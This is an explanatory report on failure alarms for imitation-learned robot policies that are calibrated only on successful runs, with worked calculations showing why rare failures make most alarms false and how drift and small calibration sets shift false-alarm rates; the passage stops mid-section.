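# Precision of Robot Failure Alarms Calibrated Only on Successful Runs When Failures Are Rare

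## What an alarm calibrated only on successful runs promises

A runtime failure detector is software that monitors a robot as it works and raises an alarm when the attempt seems to be going wrong. The robots in this report run on a learned policy, a neural network that takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs the next short stretch of movement. Engineers usually train such a policy by imitation learning, in which people demonstrate a task many times (folding a towel, putting a nut on a peg) and the network learns to reproduce what they did. A run, called a rollout in the research literature, is one attempt at one task, from start to success, failure or timeout.

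These policies work well in conditions close to those of their demonstrations but behave unpredictably elsewhere. Agia (2026) writes in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that changes in an object's shape, position or appearance, in the lighting, or even in the wording of an instruction can disrupt the most capable policies. More training data helps, but in Agia's view a deployed robot will eventually meet a situation it handles badly, however large the dataset. Nobody can tell by inspecting the network that this is about to happen, so builders add a separate monitor that can stop the robot or call a person.

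Training a classifier to tell successful runs from failed ones takes many examples of both, and a representative set of failures is hard to collect. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show a single policy failing in six ways at the simple task of putting a square nut on a peg: the nut slips out early, slips out late, lands tilted upward, downward or only slightly, or never leaves the table. A classifier trained on some of these failures may not recognise the others. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) note in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that staging failures endangers the robot and whatever is near it, but a good policy rarely fails otherwise. One of Xu and colleagues' towel-folding policies succeeded in 96% of 50 runs, leaving two failures for training.

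A robot good enough to deploy produces many successful runs. Success-only calibration sets the alarm threshold using only the scores from those runs. FAIL-Detect, the method of Xu and colleagues, is the standard example.

### From scores to a threshold

The monitor first needs a score, computed at each moment of a run, that rises as the run looks less like a success. The best-performing score in FAIL-Detect comes from a network trained on successful demonstrations to turn the robot's observations into random noise. The score is the squared distance between the network's output and the centre of that noise, which is larger for unfamiliar observations. Agia's score, STAC, instead samples many of the robot's possible next movements at each step and measures how much they disagree with those sampled a step earlier.

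The calibration works with any of these scores, including one that has seen failures. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, train their score on failed and successful runs together and still set the threshold from held-out successes alone. In its simplest form the procedure goes like this:

1. Collect n successful runs that played no part in training the score.
2. Score every moment of each run.
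3. Keep only the highest score of each run, its peak.
4. Sort the n peaks from lowest to highest.
5. Choose a target false-alarm rate α and take as threshold the peak ranked ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

From then on the alarm sounds at the first moment a new run's score exceeds the threshold.

With n = 19 and α = 5%, the rank is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 peaks. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used these values in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* for four surgical tasks, two in simulation and two on a research version of the da Vinci robot.

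Setting the threshold at the highest peak score from 19 successful runs gives a 5% chance of a false alarm on a twentieth successful run if that run is statistically like the others, so that the 20 runs could equally well have come in any order. Each run is then equally likely to have the highest peak, so the new run has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the other 19 and setting off the alarm. This holds whatever the shape of the score's distribution and however well or badly the score detects failures. The general technique is called conformal prediction.

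The "+1" in the formula accounts for the new run, and it matters when n is small. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves it out and therefore treats its false-alarm level as approximate. With 20 calibration runs and the same 5% target, the uncorrected 95% point is the 19th peak, which a new success exceeds with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. With the correction, the threshold is the 20th peak, and the probability falls to 1/21, or 4.8%. With several hundred runs, the difference almost disappears.

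By the same counting, n successful runs cannot give a bound below 1/(n+1) on the false-alarm rate, so a 5% bound requires at least 19 runs. Some published hardware tests use fewer. Agia set the threshold for a chair-pushing robot at the 95% point of 10 successful runs, which can support a bound of 1/11 at best, about 9%. Some hardware tests by Xu and colleagues have a nominal 5% level but use only 12 to 18 runs to set the width of the threshold. With 12 runs, the lowest possible bound is 7.7%.

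The run-level bound depends on taking the peak of each run. If 5% of successful runs exceed a threshold at any given moment, far more than 5% will exceed it at some point in the run. Römer and colleagues tested a constant threshold set from peaks and a threshold set separately for each moment on their own detector, averaging over target false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%. The alarm sounded on 13% of successful test runs with the constant threshold and on 35% with the other. Both figures are above target, though the tests included altered objects and starting positions. Only the constant threshold had a run-level guarantee, which such changes can break.

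FAIL-Detect uses a variant in which the threshold changes during the run. Xu and colleagues split the successful runs into two groups and average one group's scores at each moment to get a typical curve for the task. They then take the largest deviation from that curve in each run of the other group, and use these deviations to set how far the threshold sits above the curve. Because each run again contributes one worst value, the bound still applies to whole runs. A changing threshold can help because a score that is ordinary in the middle of a difficult grasp may be a bad sign while the arm is only reaching out. But when Huang and colleagues replaced the constant threshold with one of this kind, their best detector caught 87.5% of failures instead of 95.6%, while its false alarms fell from two in 80 successful runs to none.

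### What the guarantee covers

Calibration guarantees that, if a new successful run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, the probability that the alarm sounds at any point during it is at most α.

Exchangeability is the assumption that new successful runs are statistically like the calibration runs, in any order. This is a strong assumption for a robot that will work for months. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which calibrates a two-armed robot's alarm in much the same way, lists changed surroundings, operator behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors among the things that undermine it. Xu and colleagues calibrated on ordinary towel-folding and spill-wiping runs, then gave the robot a crumpled towel with a stray spatula beside it, or a towel of a new colour. With some scores, the alarm then sounded on nearly every run, including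 successful ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that many of those successes were slow and jerky enough to count as failures. That may be so, but an operator would still have had to deal with an alarm on nearly every run.

The guarantee has two smaller limits. The probability is an average over possible calibration sets, so the actual false-alarm rate for any one threshold can be above or below α. The bound also applies to each detector separately. Huang and colleagues calibrate one detector for a fixed camera and another for a wrist camera, each at 5%. If an operator lets either one stop the robot, the guaranteed upper bound on the false-alarm rate becomes 10%.

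The guarantee covers only successful runs, so the miss rate may be anything from 0 to 1. Once the 19 peaks and the threshold are fixed, the alarm catches every failure if all failures drive the score above the threshold, and none if they all leave the score low, as might happen when the robot smoothly puts the object in the wrong place. The 19 successful runs are identical in both cases, so no analysis of them can distinguish the two. A monitor that drew one random number per run, without using any data from the robot, would satisfy the guarantee but miss 95% of failures at α = 5%.

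Römer and colleagues write that their guarantee concerns how well the detector recognises successes, "not failures". Agia, who also proves such a guarantee, observes that a guarantee of detecting failures would need failure data, or assumptions about what failures look like.

Detectors calibrated to the same false-alarm rate can differ widely in how many failures they catch. Huang and colleagues calibrated a set of detectors on the same 19 successful runs per task, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%, and tested them on 320 failed runs. Actual false-alarm rates stayed between 0 and 7.5%, but detection rates ranged from 1.6% to 95.6%. Two of the detectors used the same wrist camera and world model (a network that learns how the scene should change as the robot moves) and differed only in the formula for the score. One caught 4.1% of the failures and the other 95.6%.

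A single threshold can catch one kind of failure reliably and miss another entirely. In the needle-pickup task, with the fixed camera, Huang and colleagues' own score caught all 20 runs in which simulated blood obscured the view and none of the 20 in which the gripper held the needle insecurely. Agia found something similar across tasks. STAC caught 99% of failures in a box-closing test where the robot behaved erratically, but 12% in an object-covering test where the robot failed while moving consistently. Its false-alarm rates in the two tests were 6% and 7%, so those rates alone would not have revealed the difference in detection.

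### Four rates, and one common confusion

Deciding whether to deploy such an alarm requires four quantities, which the following example illustrates. A fleet of robots does 10,000 runs a month, of which 100 fail. The alarm has a realised false-alarm rate of 5%. Its miss rate has to be assumed, for the reasons above, and is set at 10% here.

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
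| Run fails | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Run succeeds | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

- The failure rate, b, is the share of all runs that fail: 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Other names for it are the base rate and the prevalence.
- The false-alarm rate, α, is the share of successful runs on which the alarm sounds: 495 of 9,900, or 5%.
- The miss rate, β, is the share of failed runs on which the alarm never sounds: 10 of 100, or 10%. The detection rate is 1 − β, here 90%.
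- Precision is the share of alarms that sound on runs that really fail: 90 of 585, or about 15%.

Success-only calibration addresses α and none of the others. Research papers mostly report the second and third under different names. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), for instance, the "true positive rate" is the detection rate, the "true negative rate" is the share of successful runs that pass without an alarm, and "balanced accuracy" is the average of the two. For a given α and β, all three stay the same whether one run in two fails or one in ten thousand, so a reader also needs b to calculate precision from them.

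α refers to a share of successful runs, not of alarms. An operator who hears "5% false alarms" may well conclude that 95 alarms in 100 are real. In the fleet, the 495 good runs that trigger an alarm are 5% of all good runs but account for 85% of all alarms.

Specialists also make the mistake of assuming that a low false-alarm rate is enough to make most warnings real. Agia explains that the calibration keeps the false-alarm rate low, "such that any warnings are likely failures". That was true in his own experiments. About a third of the runs in the box-closing test failed, and at the detection and false-alarm rates he measured there, roughly nine warnings in ten would have been real. This was due partly to the low false-alarm rate and partly to how often the robot failed, and nobody would deploy a robot that failed that often.

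## Working out what share of alarms is real

An alarm's precision follows from the other three rates by counting. Take any number of runs, N. Of these, bN fail, and the alarm sounds on a share 1 − β of them, which makes b(1 − β)N real alarms. The remaining (1 − b)N runs succeed, and the alarm sounds on a share α of them, which makes (1 − b)αN false alarms. Dividing the real alarms by all the alarms gives the precision, and N cancels:

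precision = b(1 − β) / [b(1 − β) + (1 − b)α]

For the fleet, b(1 − β) is 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 and (1 − b)α is 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. Precision is therefore 0.009 / 0.0585, or 15.4%, which matches the earlier count of 90 real alarms among 585. A fleet ten times the size would have ten times as many alarms and the same precision.

All three rates have to use the same unit, which here is the run. The formula does not work if the false-alarm rate is per second or per camera frame and the failure rate is per run.

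In the next table, α stays at the fleet's 5% and β at its 10%, and only the robots' failure rate changes. The last column gives the precision of an alarm that has the same α but never misses a failure.

| Failure rate | Real alarms per 10,000 runs | False alarms per 10,000 runs | Precision | Precision with no misses |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 94.7% | 95.2% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 66.7% | 69.0% |
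| 5% | 450 | 475 | 48.6% | 51.3% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15.4% | 16.8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% | 2.0% |

When failures are uncommon, nearly every run is a success, so the number of false alarms stays near 500 while the number of real alarms falls in proportion to the failure rate. With a good detector, about half the alarms are real when the failure rate roughly equals the false-alarm rate. When failures are much rarer than that, precision is close to b(1 − β)/α, so a tenfold drop in failures cuts precision nearly tenfold.

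Catching more of the fleet's failures would barely change how often an alarm turns out to be real. If the alarm caught all 100 failures instead of 90, there would still be 495 false alarms, and precision would rise from 15.4% to 16.8%. The ten extra catches might be well worth having for other reasons. Halving the false-alarm rate to 2.5%, while still missing ten failures, would raise precision to 26.7%.

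### The same calculation in odds

Dividing the real alarms by the false ones gives the odds that an alarm is real, and the formula splits into two factors:

odds that an alarm is real = b/(1 − b) × (1 − β)/α

The first factor is the odds that a run fails, before considering whether the alarm sounded. It depends on the robot and its work. The second factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the alarm is to sound on a failed run than on a successful one. It depends on the detector and the kinds of failure that occur. For the fleet, the odds that an alarm is real are 1/99 × 0.90/0.05, or 18/99, which is two real alarms for every eleven false ones.

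With a likelihood ratio of 18, an alarm raises the probability that a run will fail from 1% to 15.4%. The monitor from the previous section that drew a random number for each run would have a ratio of exactly 1, because it is as likely to sound on a successful run as on a failed one. Only 1% of its alarms would be real, the same as the overall failure rate. At a ratio of 18, about five out of six alarms are false, but they still identify runs worth checking far better than chance does.

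For most alarms to be real, the likelihood ratio has to exceed the odds against failure, which are 99 to 1 in the fleet. With a 10% miss rate, that requires a false-alarm rate below 0.91%. For nine alarms in ten to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.10%. The counting rule in the previous section requires at least 109 successful calibration runs to guarantee the first rate and 989 to guarantee the second, compared with 19 for a 5% bound. These counts are optimistic because a stricter threshold usually raises the miss rate β above 10%.

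When the alarm stays silent, the chance that the run is good is only slightly higher than for the fleet as a whole, 99.9% compared with 99%. In the same counts, the alarm stays silent on 9,415 runs, and 10 of those fail.

### Axelsson's argument about computer intrusions

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before roboticists did. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied the calculation to software that searches computer logs for signs of an attack. The base-rate fallacy is judging a warning by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson, who credits the approach to earlier work by Matthews, introduces it with a medical example. A test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only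 about a 1% chance of being ill.

He then imagines a small installation with a few dozen users and a million log records a day. He assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 come from an attack. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a detection rate of 70%, which he thinks more realistic, the share falls only to 58%. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect detection.

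Axelsson concludes that the false-alarm rate, more than the detection rate, limits what such a system can do. He sees no reason for this to improve, because faster computers produce more records and attacks are unlikely to increase as quickly. He repeats both points in the 2000 journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He says that his inputs were assumptions, and real counts of attempted intrusions were hard to get. But his conclusion holds even if those inputs are far off. If attacks were ten times as common as he assumed, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean that more than four in five alarms were false.

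Two decades later, machine-learning intrusion detectors were still far from the required rate. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) found that most had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions reaching 1 in 1,000.

The robot fleet's failures are 500 times as common as the intrusions in Axelsson's example, so a false-alarm rate a little under 1 in 100 would make half its alarms real. That target is demanding for a detector calibrated at 5%, but far less strict than 1 in 100,000.

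An example from airport security closely resembles the fleet. In *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, Cazares (2015) describes an imaginary air cargo scanner that checks 10,100 items, of which 100 contain explosives. The scanner catches 90 of them and raises 500 false alarms, so its precision is 15%. Cazares points out that developers and operators judge such a scanner by different numbers. Developers look at how many threats it catches and how many harmless items it flags, and by those measures she calls the scanner excellent. Operators see only the alarms, most of which are false.

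### Why test results look better

Published tests of failure detectors are usually designed from the developer's point of view, and they contain far more failures than a working robot would produce.

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) test a failure detector calibrated only on successful runs. It monitors software agents, which are language models that use tools to handle requests from airline and retail customers. The detector measures how far an agent's internal activity, text and tool errors depart from those on successful runs. The agents failed 144 of the 165 test runs, or 87%. With the threshold set for 10% false alarms, the detector caught 63% of the failures, and its precision was 0.98.

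Naagarajan and Streif then put the same detection and false-alarm rates into the precision formula with lower failure rates.

| Target false-alarm rate | Detection rate | Precision in the test (87% fail) | Precision if 5% fail | Precision if 1% fail |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 63% | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 58% | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

The precision of 0.98 is only modestly above the 0.87 that an alarm sounding at random would have scored, because 87% of those runs failed. The lower figures are also rough, because they depend on a false-alarm rate measured on only 21 successful runs. A precision of 0.978 corresponds to 91 real alarms and 2 false ones, and one more false alarm would have raised the measured false-alarm rate by almost five percentage points.

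Robot tests have the same imbalance. Huang and colleagues tested their surgical detector on 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. They caused 230 of the failures deliberately, for instance by forcing the gripper open or freezing the camera image. Without interference, the robots failed in 21 of 80 runs, about a quarter, whereas four-fifths of the runs in the test set were failures. The detector raised 306 real alarms and 2 false ones in the test, a precision of 99.4%. If 1% of runs failed, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of 28%.

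Tests on physical robots can be smaller still. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses 11 failed and 8 successful attempts at a stove task, and 14 failed and 8 successful attempts at a cup task. With eight successes, the observed false-alarm rate can only be 0%, 12.5%, 25% and so on. Such a test cannot distinguish an alarm suited to a fleet with a 1% failure rate from one that would overwhelm its operators with false alarms.

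Researchers fill test sets with failures because they cannot estimate the miss rate without them, and at a 1% failure rate, collecting 100 failures would take about 10,000 runs. But the precision measured on such a test set does not apply to deployment, where failures are rarer. If a publication gives the detection and false-alarm rates, a reader can put them into the formula with a realistic b. If it gives only the precision and the mix of runs, the reader can use the odds form instead. In Naagarajan and Streif's test, the odds that an alarm was real were 91 to 2. Dividing these by the test set's odds of failure, 144 to 21, gives a likelihood ratio of 6.6. Multiplying that ratio by the fleet's odds of failure, 1 to 99, gives a precision of about 6%.

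The usual summary scores do not show how few alarms are real. Agia reports detection and false-alarm rates, detection time, accuracy and balanced accuracy, but not precision. Balanced accuracy does not change with the failure rate, and the fleet's alarm scores 92.5% on it. Plain accuracy does depend on the failure rate, but it is also misleading. The fleet's alarm classifies 9,495 of 10,000 runs correctly, or 95%, while an alarm that never sounded would score 99%.

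Many papers report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare failures are, because it always compares one run of each kind. It also averages over every possible threshold, including many with false-alarm rates that no operator would accept. Naagarajan and Streif's detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.86 on the runs described above, but that is compatible with a precision of 0.98 or 0.06.

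### A better robot has a less precise alarm

Precision depends on how often the robot fails, so it falls when the robot improves. Suppose engineers retrain the fleet's policy and halve its failures, from 100 a month to 50. With the same α and β, the alarm now sounds on 45 failures and about 498 good runs, and precision falls from 15.4% to 8.3%. An operator who watched only precision would think the alarm had become worse, although it works as well as before, and might think it had improved if the robots began to fail more often.

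Published results for real policies show the same pattern. In *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on four policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. All four performed simulated tabletop tasks from a set called LIBERO. These policies turn random noise into an action step by step, and the detector Rao and colleagues propose measures how sharply the path from noise to action bends. They set its threshold using 50 successful runs, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 10%.

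Rao and colleagues report the number of failures and the realised false-alarm rate for each policy, but not precision. In the last two columns below, precision is calculated from their figures.

| Policy | Failures / test runs | Realised false-alarm rate | Detection rate | Precision with no misses | Precision at the measured detection rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| π0.5 | 58 / 1,936 | 9.7% | 85% | 24% | 21% |
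| VLA-JEPA | 103 / 1,936 | 9.7% | 82% | 37% | 32% |
| SmolVLA | 139 / 737 | 10.1% | 87% | 70% | 67% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 231 / 738 | 9.4% | 53% | 83% | 72% |

π0.5 was the best of the four policies and had the least precise alarm. At a 9.7% false-alarm rate, its 1,878 successes produce about 182 false alarms, so even a detector that caught all 58 failures would be right only 24% of the time. GR00T N1.7, which Rao and colleagues describe as severely undertrained on these tasks, failed in nearly a third of its runs. The detector missed almost half of those failures, and yet 72% of its alarms would have been real. Anyone choosing a detector by its precision would prefer the one attached to the worst robot.

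The precision figures for π0.5 are slightly too low. Rao and colleagues removed the runs used to train some of the competing detectors, which included 16 failures. This lowered the failure rate from 3.7% to 3.0%. At 3.7%, the ceiling on precision would be 28% instead of 24%. The choice of detector hardly affects the ceiling, because nearly all the detectors had realised false-alarm rates close to 10%.

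To keep precision steady as a policy improves, an operator would have to lower the false-alarm rate, α, in proportion to the failure rate. If a fleet's failure rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, α would have to be about 0.5% to keep precision at 15%.

### When the miss rate changes along with the failures

All of these projections change b and hold β fixed. That would be correct if a better policy or an easier workload reduced every kind of failure by the same proportion. The overall miss rate is an average over the kinds of failure that occur, weighted by how common each is, so it changes when the mix of failures changes.

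Suppose that 88 of the fleet's 100 failures are dropped objects, which the alarm always catches, and 12 are objects set down smoothly in the wrong place, of which it catches 2. That gives the 90% detection rate assumed so far. Engineers then fix the gripper, and only 8 drops a month remain. The alarm now catches 10 of 20 failures, so the miss rate has risen from 10% to 50% although the detector is unchanged. Precision falls to 2.0%, whereas the formula with a constant β would have predicted 3.5%.

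There is good evidence that detection depends heavily on the kind of failure. With the wrist camera, Huang and colleagues' detector caught 98.7% of induced failures but 87.8% of natural ones. With the fixed camera, it caught 56.5% and 20.0%. A miss rate measured mostly on induced failures can therefore be too low for a robot whose failures occur naturally. The two groups contained different kinds of failure, so the comparison does not show that inducing a failure in itself makes it easier to catch.

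Rao and colleagues' detector responds to hesitation, so it tends to miss failures in which the policy is confident, such as a run in which the robot misread its instruction and turned on the wrong burner. It also misses failures in tasks that need fine precision, such as pressing a small microwave button, where a tiny error is enough to miss. Across two sets of simulated tasks and four policies, its detection rate ranged from 40% to 87% at about the same false-alarm rate.

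The miss rate also changes when the same monitor is used with a different policy. *RESCUE* (2026) tests a monitor based on the number of steps since the robot last made progress. At a nominal 5% setting, it raised an alarm on 88% of failures with the policy OpenVLA-OFT but only 52% with the policy π0.5. The actual false-alarm rate was just over 7% for both. If 1% of runs failed, precision would be 10.9% for OpenVLA-OFT and 6.9% for π0.5.

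None of this establishes that better policies have failures that are harder to detect. In the LIBERO results of Rao and colleagues, the detection rate was lowest for the worst policy, and they suspect that too little training had left its internal signals noisy. The relationship therefore has to be checked for each robot. Underestimating the miss rate β can distort the precision estimate much more than overestimating it. The fleet's detection rate can rise only from 90% to 100%, which adds 1.4 points to precision. If it fell to 20%, as with natural failures seen through Huang and colleagues' fixed camera, only 20 of 515 alarms would be real, a precision of 3.9%. The last column of the first table is therefore an upper limit on precision for a given b and α, and the column beside it holds only while the miss rate stays at 10%.

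The false-alarm rate may also change. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps learning after deployment. Its false-alarm rate on successful runs was 8 to 9% across the ordinary simulated test suites, but 19 to 37% when several conditions changed together and failures became frequent. Suppose such a change raised the fleet's failure rate from 1% to 5% while the detection rate stayed at 90%. With a constant false-alarm rate of 8.5%, precision would rise from about 10% to 36%. If the false-alarm rate also rose to 30%, precision would reach only 14%, and the alarm would sound on about a third of all runs.

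## Measuring the failure rate and the false-alarm rate in deployment

To predict precision for a particular fleet, an operator needs that fleet's failure rate and realised false-alarm rate. Published failure rates are poor substitutes, because researchers often choose them. In its simulations, *Streaming Failure Forecasting* dimmed the lights or moved the camera by whichever of several amounts brought the failure rate closest to 40%. Its tests on real arms kept only tasks with at least seven successes and seven failures.

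### Choosing what to count

Because α and β are shares of runs, b must be a share of runs too. The choice of unit can change which type of task looks less reliable. In *RoboTeam* (2026), AI agents control simulated robot arms and retry any step that goes wrong. In the median Relay task, every handover failed at least once, yet the agents completed 8 of the 9 Relay tasks. In Mosaic, the median step-failure rate was 23%, but the median task had 162 steps and the agents completed 5 of 9. Relay therefore looks less reliable than Mosaic when counting failed steps, but more reliable when counting completed tasks. *RoboTeam* favours the step count as a guide to practical use, since a failed step on a real robot can break a part or stop a line.

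If outcomes are counted per run, a run in which the robot drops an object, picks it up again and finishes the task is a success, and an alarm during the drop is a false alarm. An operator can count the drop as a failure instead, but must then apply the same rule to the calibration runs.

Measuring precision over units longer than a run makes an alarm look better than it is. Suppose each of the fleet's robots does 50 runs a shift, and runs fail independently of one another. At a 1% failure rate, about 40% of shifts contain a failure. The alarm sounds at least once in 95% of shifts, so in a log kept by shift, about 41% of the shifts with an alarm would also have a failure, even though only 15% of the individual alarms are real. Hourly counts are useful for staffing. If a run takes three minutes, the fleet's 585 monthly alarms come to a little more than one per robot-hour.

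A single failure rate for the whole fleet can also hide large differences between tasks. Suppose the fleet's 10,000 runs are divided between an easy task and a hard one, and the alarm has a 5% false-alarm rate and a 10% miss rate on both.

| Task | Runs | Failures | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 8,000 | 20 | 18 | 399 | 4.3% |
| Hard | 2,000 | 80 | 72 | 96 | 42.9% |
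| Both | 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15.4% |

The overall figure of 15% is wrong for both tasks. An operator who knew only that figure might ignore alarms on the hard task, where nearly half are real. Precision can also vary between phases of a task. If most failures happen while the robot is placing an object, an alarm raised while it is still reaching for one is more likely to be false than one raised during placement.

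Failure rates can differ as much between robots in one fleet as between tasks. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports 9,834 attempts by a fleet of 96 robots, almost as many as the example fleet makes in a month. Two robots succeeded in most of their attempts, while two others failed in most of theirs. The paper also reports 30 fault incidents on 22 robots, about three per thousand attempts. It records system errors separately from failed attempts. An operator has to decide whether a run that ends in a system error counts as a failure. These robots were collecting experience to learn from, so their failure rates are no guide to those of a fleet in production.

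### Estimating a small failure rate

An operator who has seen no failures can still put an upper limit on the failure rate b. The chance of n successful runs in a row is (1 − b)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once b exceeds about 3/n. After n runs without a failure, the operator can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that b is below about 3/n. This limit is 1% after 300 runs without a failure and 0.1% after 3,000.

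This limit on b also limits precision. After 300 clean runs, an operator with a 5% false-alarm rate can expect no more than about one alarm in six to be real, even if the detector never misses a failure. After 3,000 clean runs, that limit falls to 2%. The operator can therefore learn, before seeing any failures, that most alarms will be false.

Even after failures occur, a small count leaves a wide range of plausible failure rates. Five failures in 500 runs give an estimated failure rate of 1%, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 2.3%. With the fleet's α and β, precision could be from 6% to 30%. A month with 100 failures in 10,000 runs narrows the interval for the failure rate to 0.8% to 1.2%, and the range for precision to 13% to 18%.

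These intervals are too narrow if failures come in clusters. A worn gripper may spoil 20 runs in a row before anyone replaces it, and those 20 failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to 20.

Mistakes in judging outcomes can distort the estimates more than small samples do. If an inspector wrongly marks 1% of successful runs as failures, the fleet's log gains 99 false failures, and b appears to be 2% instead of 1%. An operator who looks for failures only among the runs that set off the alarm undercounts them, finding 90 of the 100.

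### How far the realised false-alarm rate can be from its target

The operator chooses the target false-alarm rate, but the realised rate depends on which successful runs are in the calibration set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) shows that with n independent calibration runs and a target rate α, the realised rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters α(n+1) and (1−α)(n+1), provided no two scores tie and α(n+1) is a whole number. For 19 runs and a 5% target, the distribution is Beta(1, 19).

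The threshold is the highest of the 19 peak scores, so the realised false-alarm rate exceeds a value x when none of the 19 runs is among the highest-scoring fraction x of successful runs. The probability of this is (1 − x)¹⁹. The realised rate therefore has a 38% chance of exceeding the 5% target and a 5% chance of exceeding 14.6%. At 14.6%, the fleet would have about 1,445 false alarms a month instead of 495, and its precision would be about 6% instead of 15%.

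The table gives the 5th to 95th percentile range of the realised rate. The precision column uses the fleet's failure rate and a 10% miss rate throughout.

| Successful calibration runs | Realised false-alarm rate | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 19 | 0.3% to 14.6% | 77% to 6% |
| 99 | 2.0% to 9.0% | 31% to 9% |
| 999 | 3.9% to 6.2% | 19% to 13% |

The 77% is too optimistic, because the very high threshold behind it would probably miss more failures.

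An operator normally calibrates once and then uses the threshold for months. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) points out that an unlucky calibration set makes the error systematic. There will be too many false alarms every month until someone recalibrates.

One remedy is to calibrate at a stricter level than required. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to choose that level so that the realised false-alarm rate stays below α with a stated confidence. To be 95% confident of a realised rate below 5%, an operator needs at least 59 successful runs and, with exactly 59, has to set the threshold at the highest of their peaks, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The average false-alarm rate is then 1.7%, but the stricter threshold probably misses more failures.

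All of this assumes that the runs are independent, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. Nineteen runs recorded on one afternoon with one batch of parts carry less information than 19 runs spread over a month.

An operator can measure the realised false-alarm rate more directly by logging alarms for a trial period without letting them stop the robots, then counting how many sounded on successful runs. If the true rate is 5%, the margin of error is about three percentage points with 200 successful runs and 0.4 points with a month's 9,900.

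False alarms also have to be counted by run. At a nominal 5% level, *Robot-WATCHDOG* flagged between 0.2% and 3% of the moments in good runs, but the share of good runs with at least one flag could be considerably higher.

### When conditions change

A measured false-alarm rate stays valid only while the robot and its surroundings stay the same. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* tested how quickly the rate becomes invalid when they change. A simulated arm worked through blocks of 60 runs. Between blocks, the lighting, object colour, camera position or robot wear was changed, and the monitors received no signal of the change. The target false-alarm rate was 10%.

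SAFE, an earlier detector whose threshold stays fixed after calibration, had actual false-alarm rates between 8.2% and 23.2% across six sets of tasks. If the fleet's false-alarm rate rose by the same factor as in the worst set, from 5% to 11.6%, its precision would fall from 15% to 7%.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* proposes a learning monitor that kept its false-alarm rate at the 8 to 9% reported earlier by adjusting its threshold. The threshold moves a little after every successful run, up if the alarm sounded and down if it did not. With a 10% target, each upward step is nine times as large as a downward one, so the steps balance when one successful run in ten sets off the alarm. After N successful runs, the average false-alarm rate is within 21/N of the target, or about two percentage points after 1,000 runs. Because this is an average over the whole period, it can stay near the target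 even if one week has many false alarms, as long as other weeks have few.

This adjustment did not keep up when the light and the objects changed together, and the monitor's false-alarm rate reached 19–37%. A version with the same moving threshold but a score that did not learn reached 14–28%. The failure rate also rose, from 12–26% under ordinary conditions to 45–78%.

Adjusting the threshold this way requires knowing how each run ended. When the researchers updated it after every run, including failures, the false-alarm rate in one set of tasks fell to 0.5%, but the detection rate dropped from 94% to 29%. Failures were common in those tasks, and each alarm on a failed run pushed the threshold higher. Updating after every run would do much less harm in a fleet where 1% of runs fail, because holding total alarms to 5% of runs would still allow about 410 false alarms a month instead of 495.

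An alarm can become worse at telling failures from successes even while its false-alarm rate stays steady. The researchers also replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms, switching between tasks or policy versions without warning. The AUROC of a monitor that did not learn fell from 0.62 to 0.54, close to chance.

The evidence on false alarms under drift comes only from simulation. For the real arms, the researchers had five calibration runs per task, too few for a 10% false-alarm target, which needs at least nine successful runs. They set a 50% target instead and did not report the actual false-alarm rate.

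### What the number of alarms reveals

An operator who knows α can learn something about failures from the alarm count alone, without checking any run. In N runs, no more than about αN alarms should be false, because only successful runs can produce false alarms and there are at most N of those. Any alarms beyond that number must be real:

real alarms ≥ A − αN

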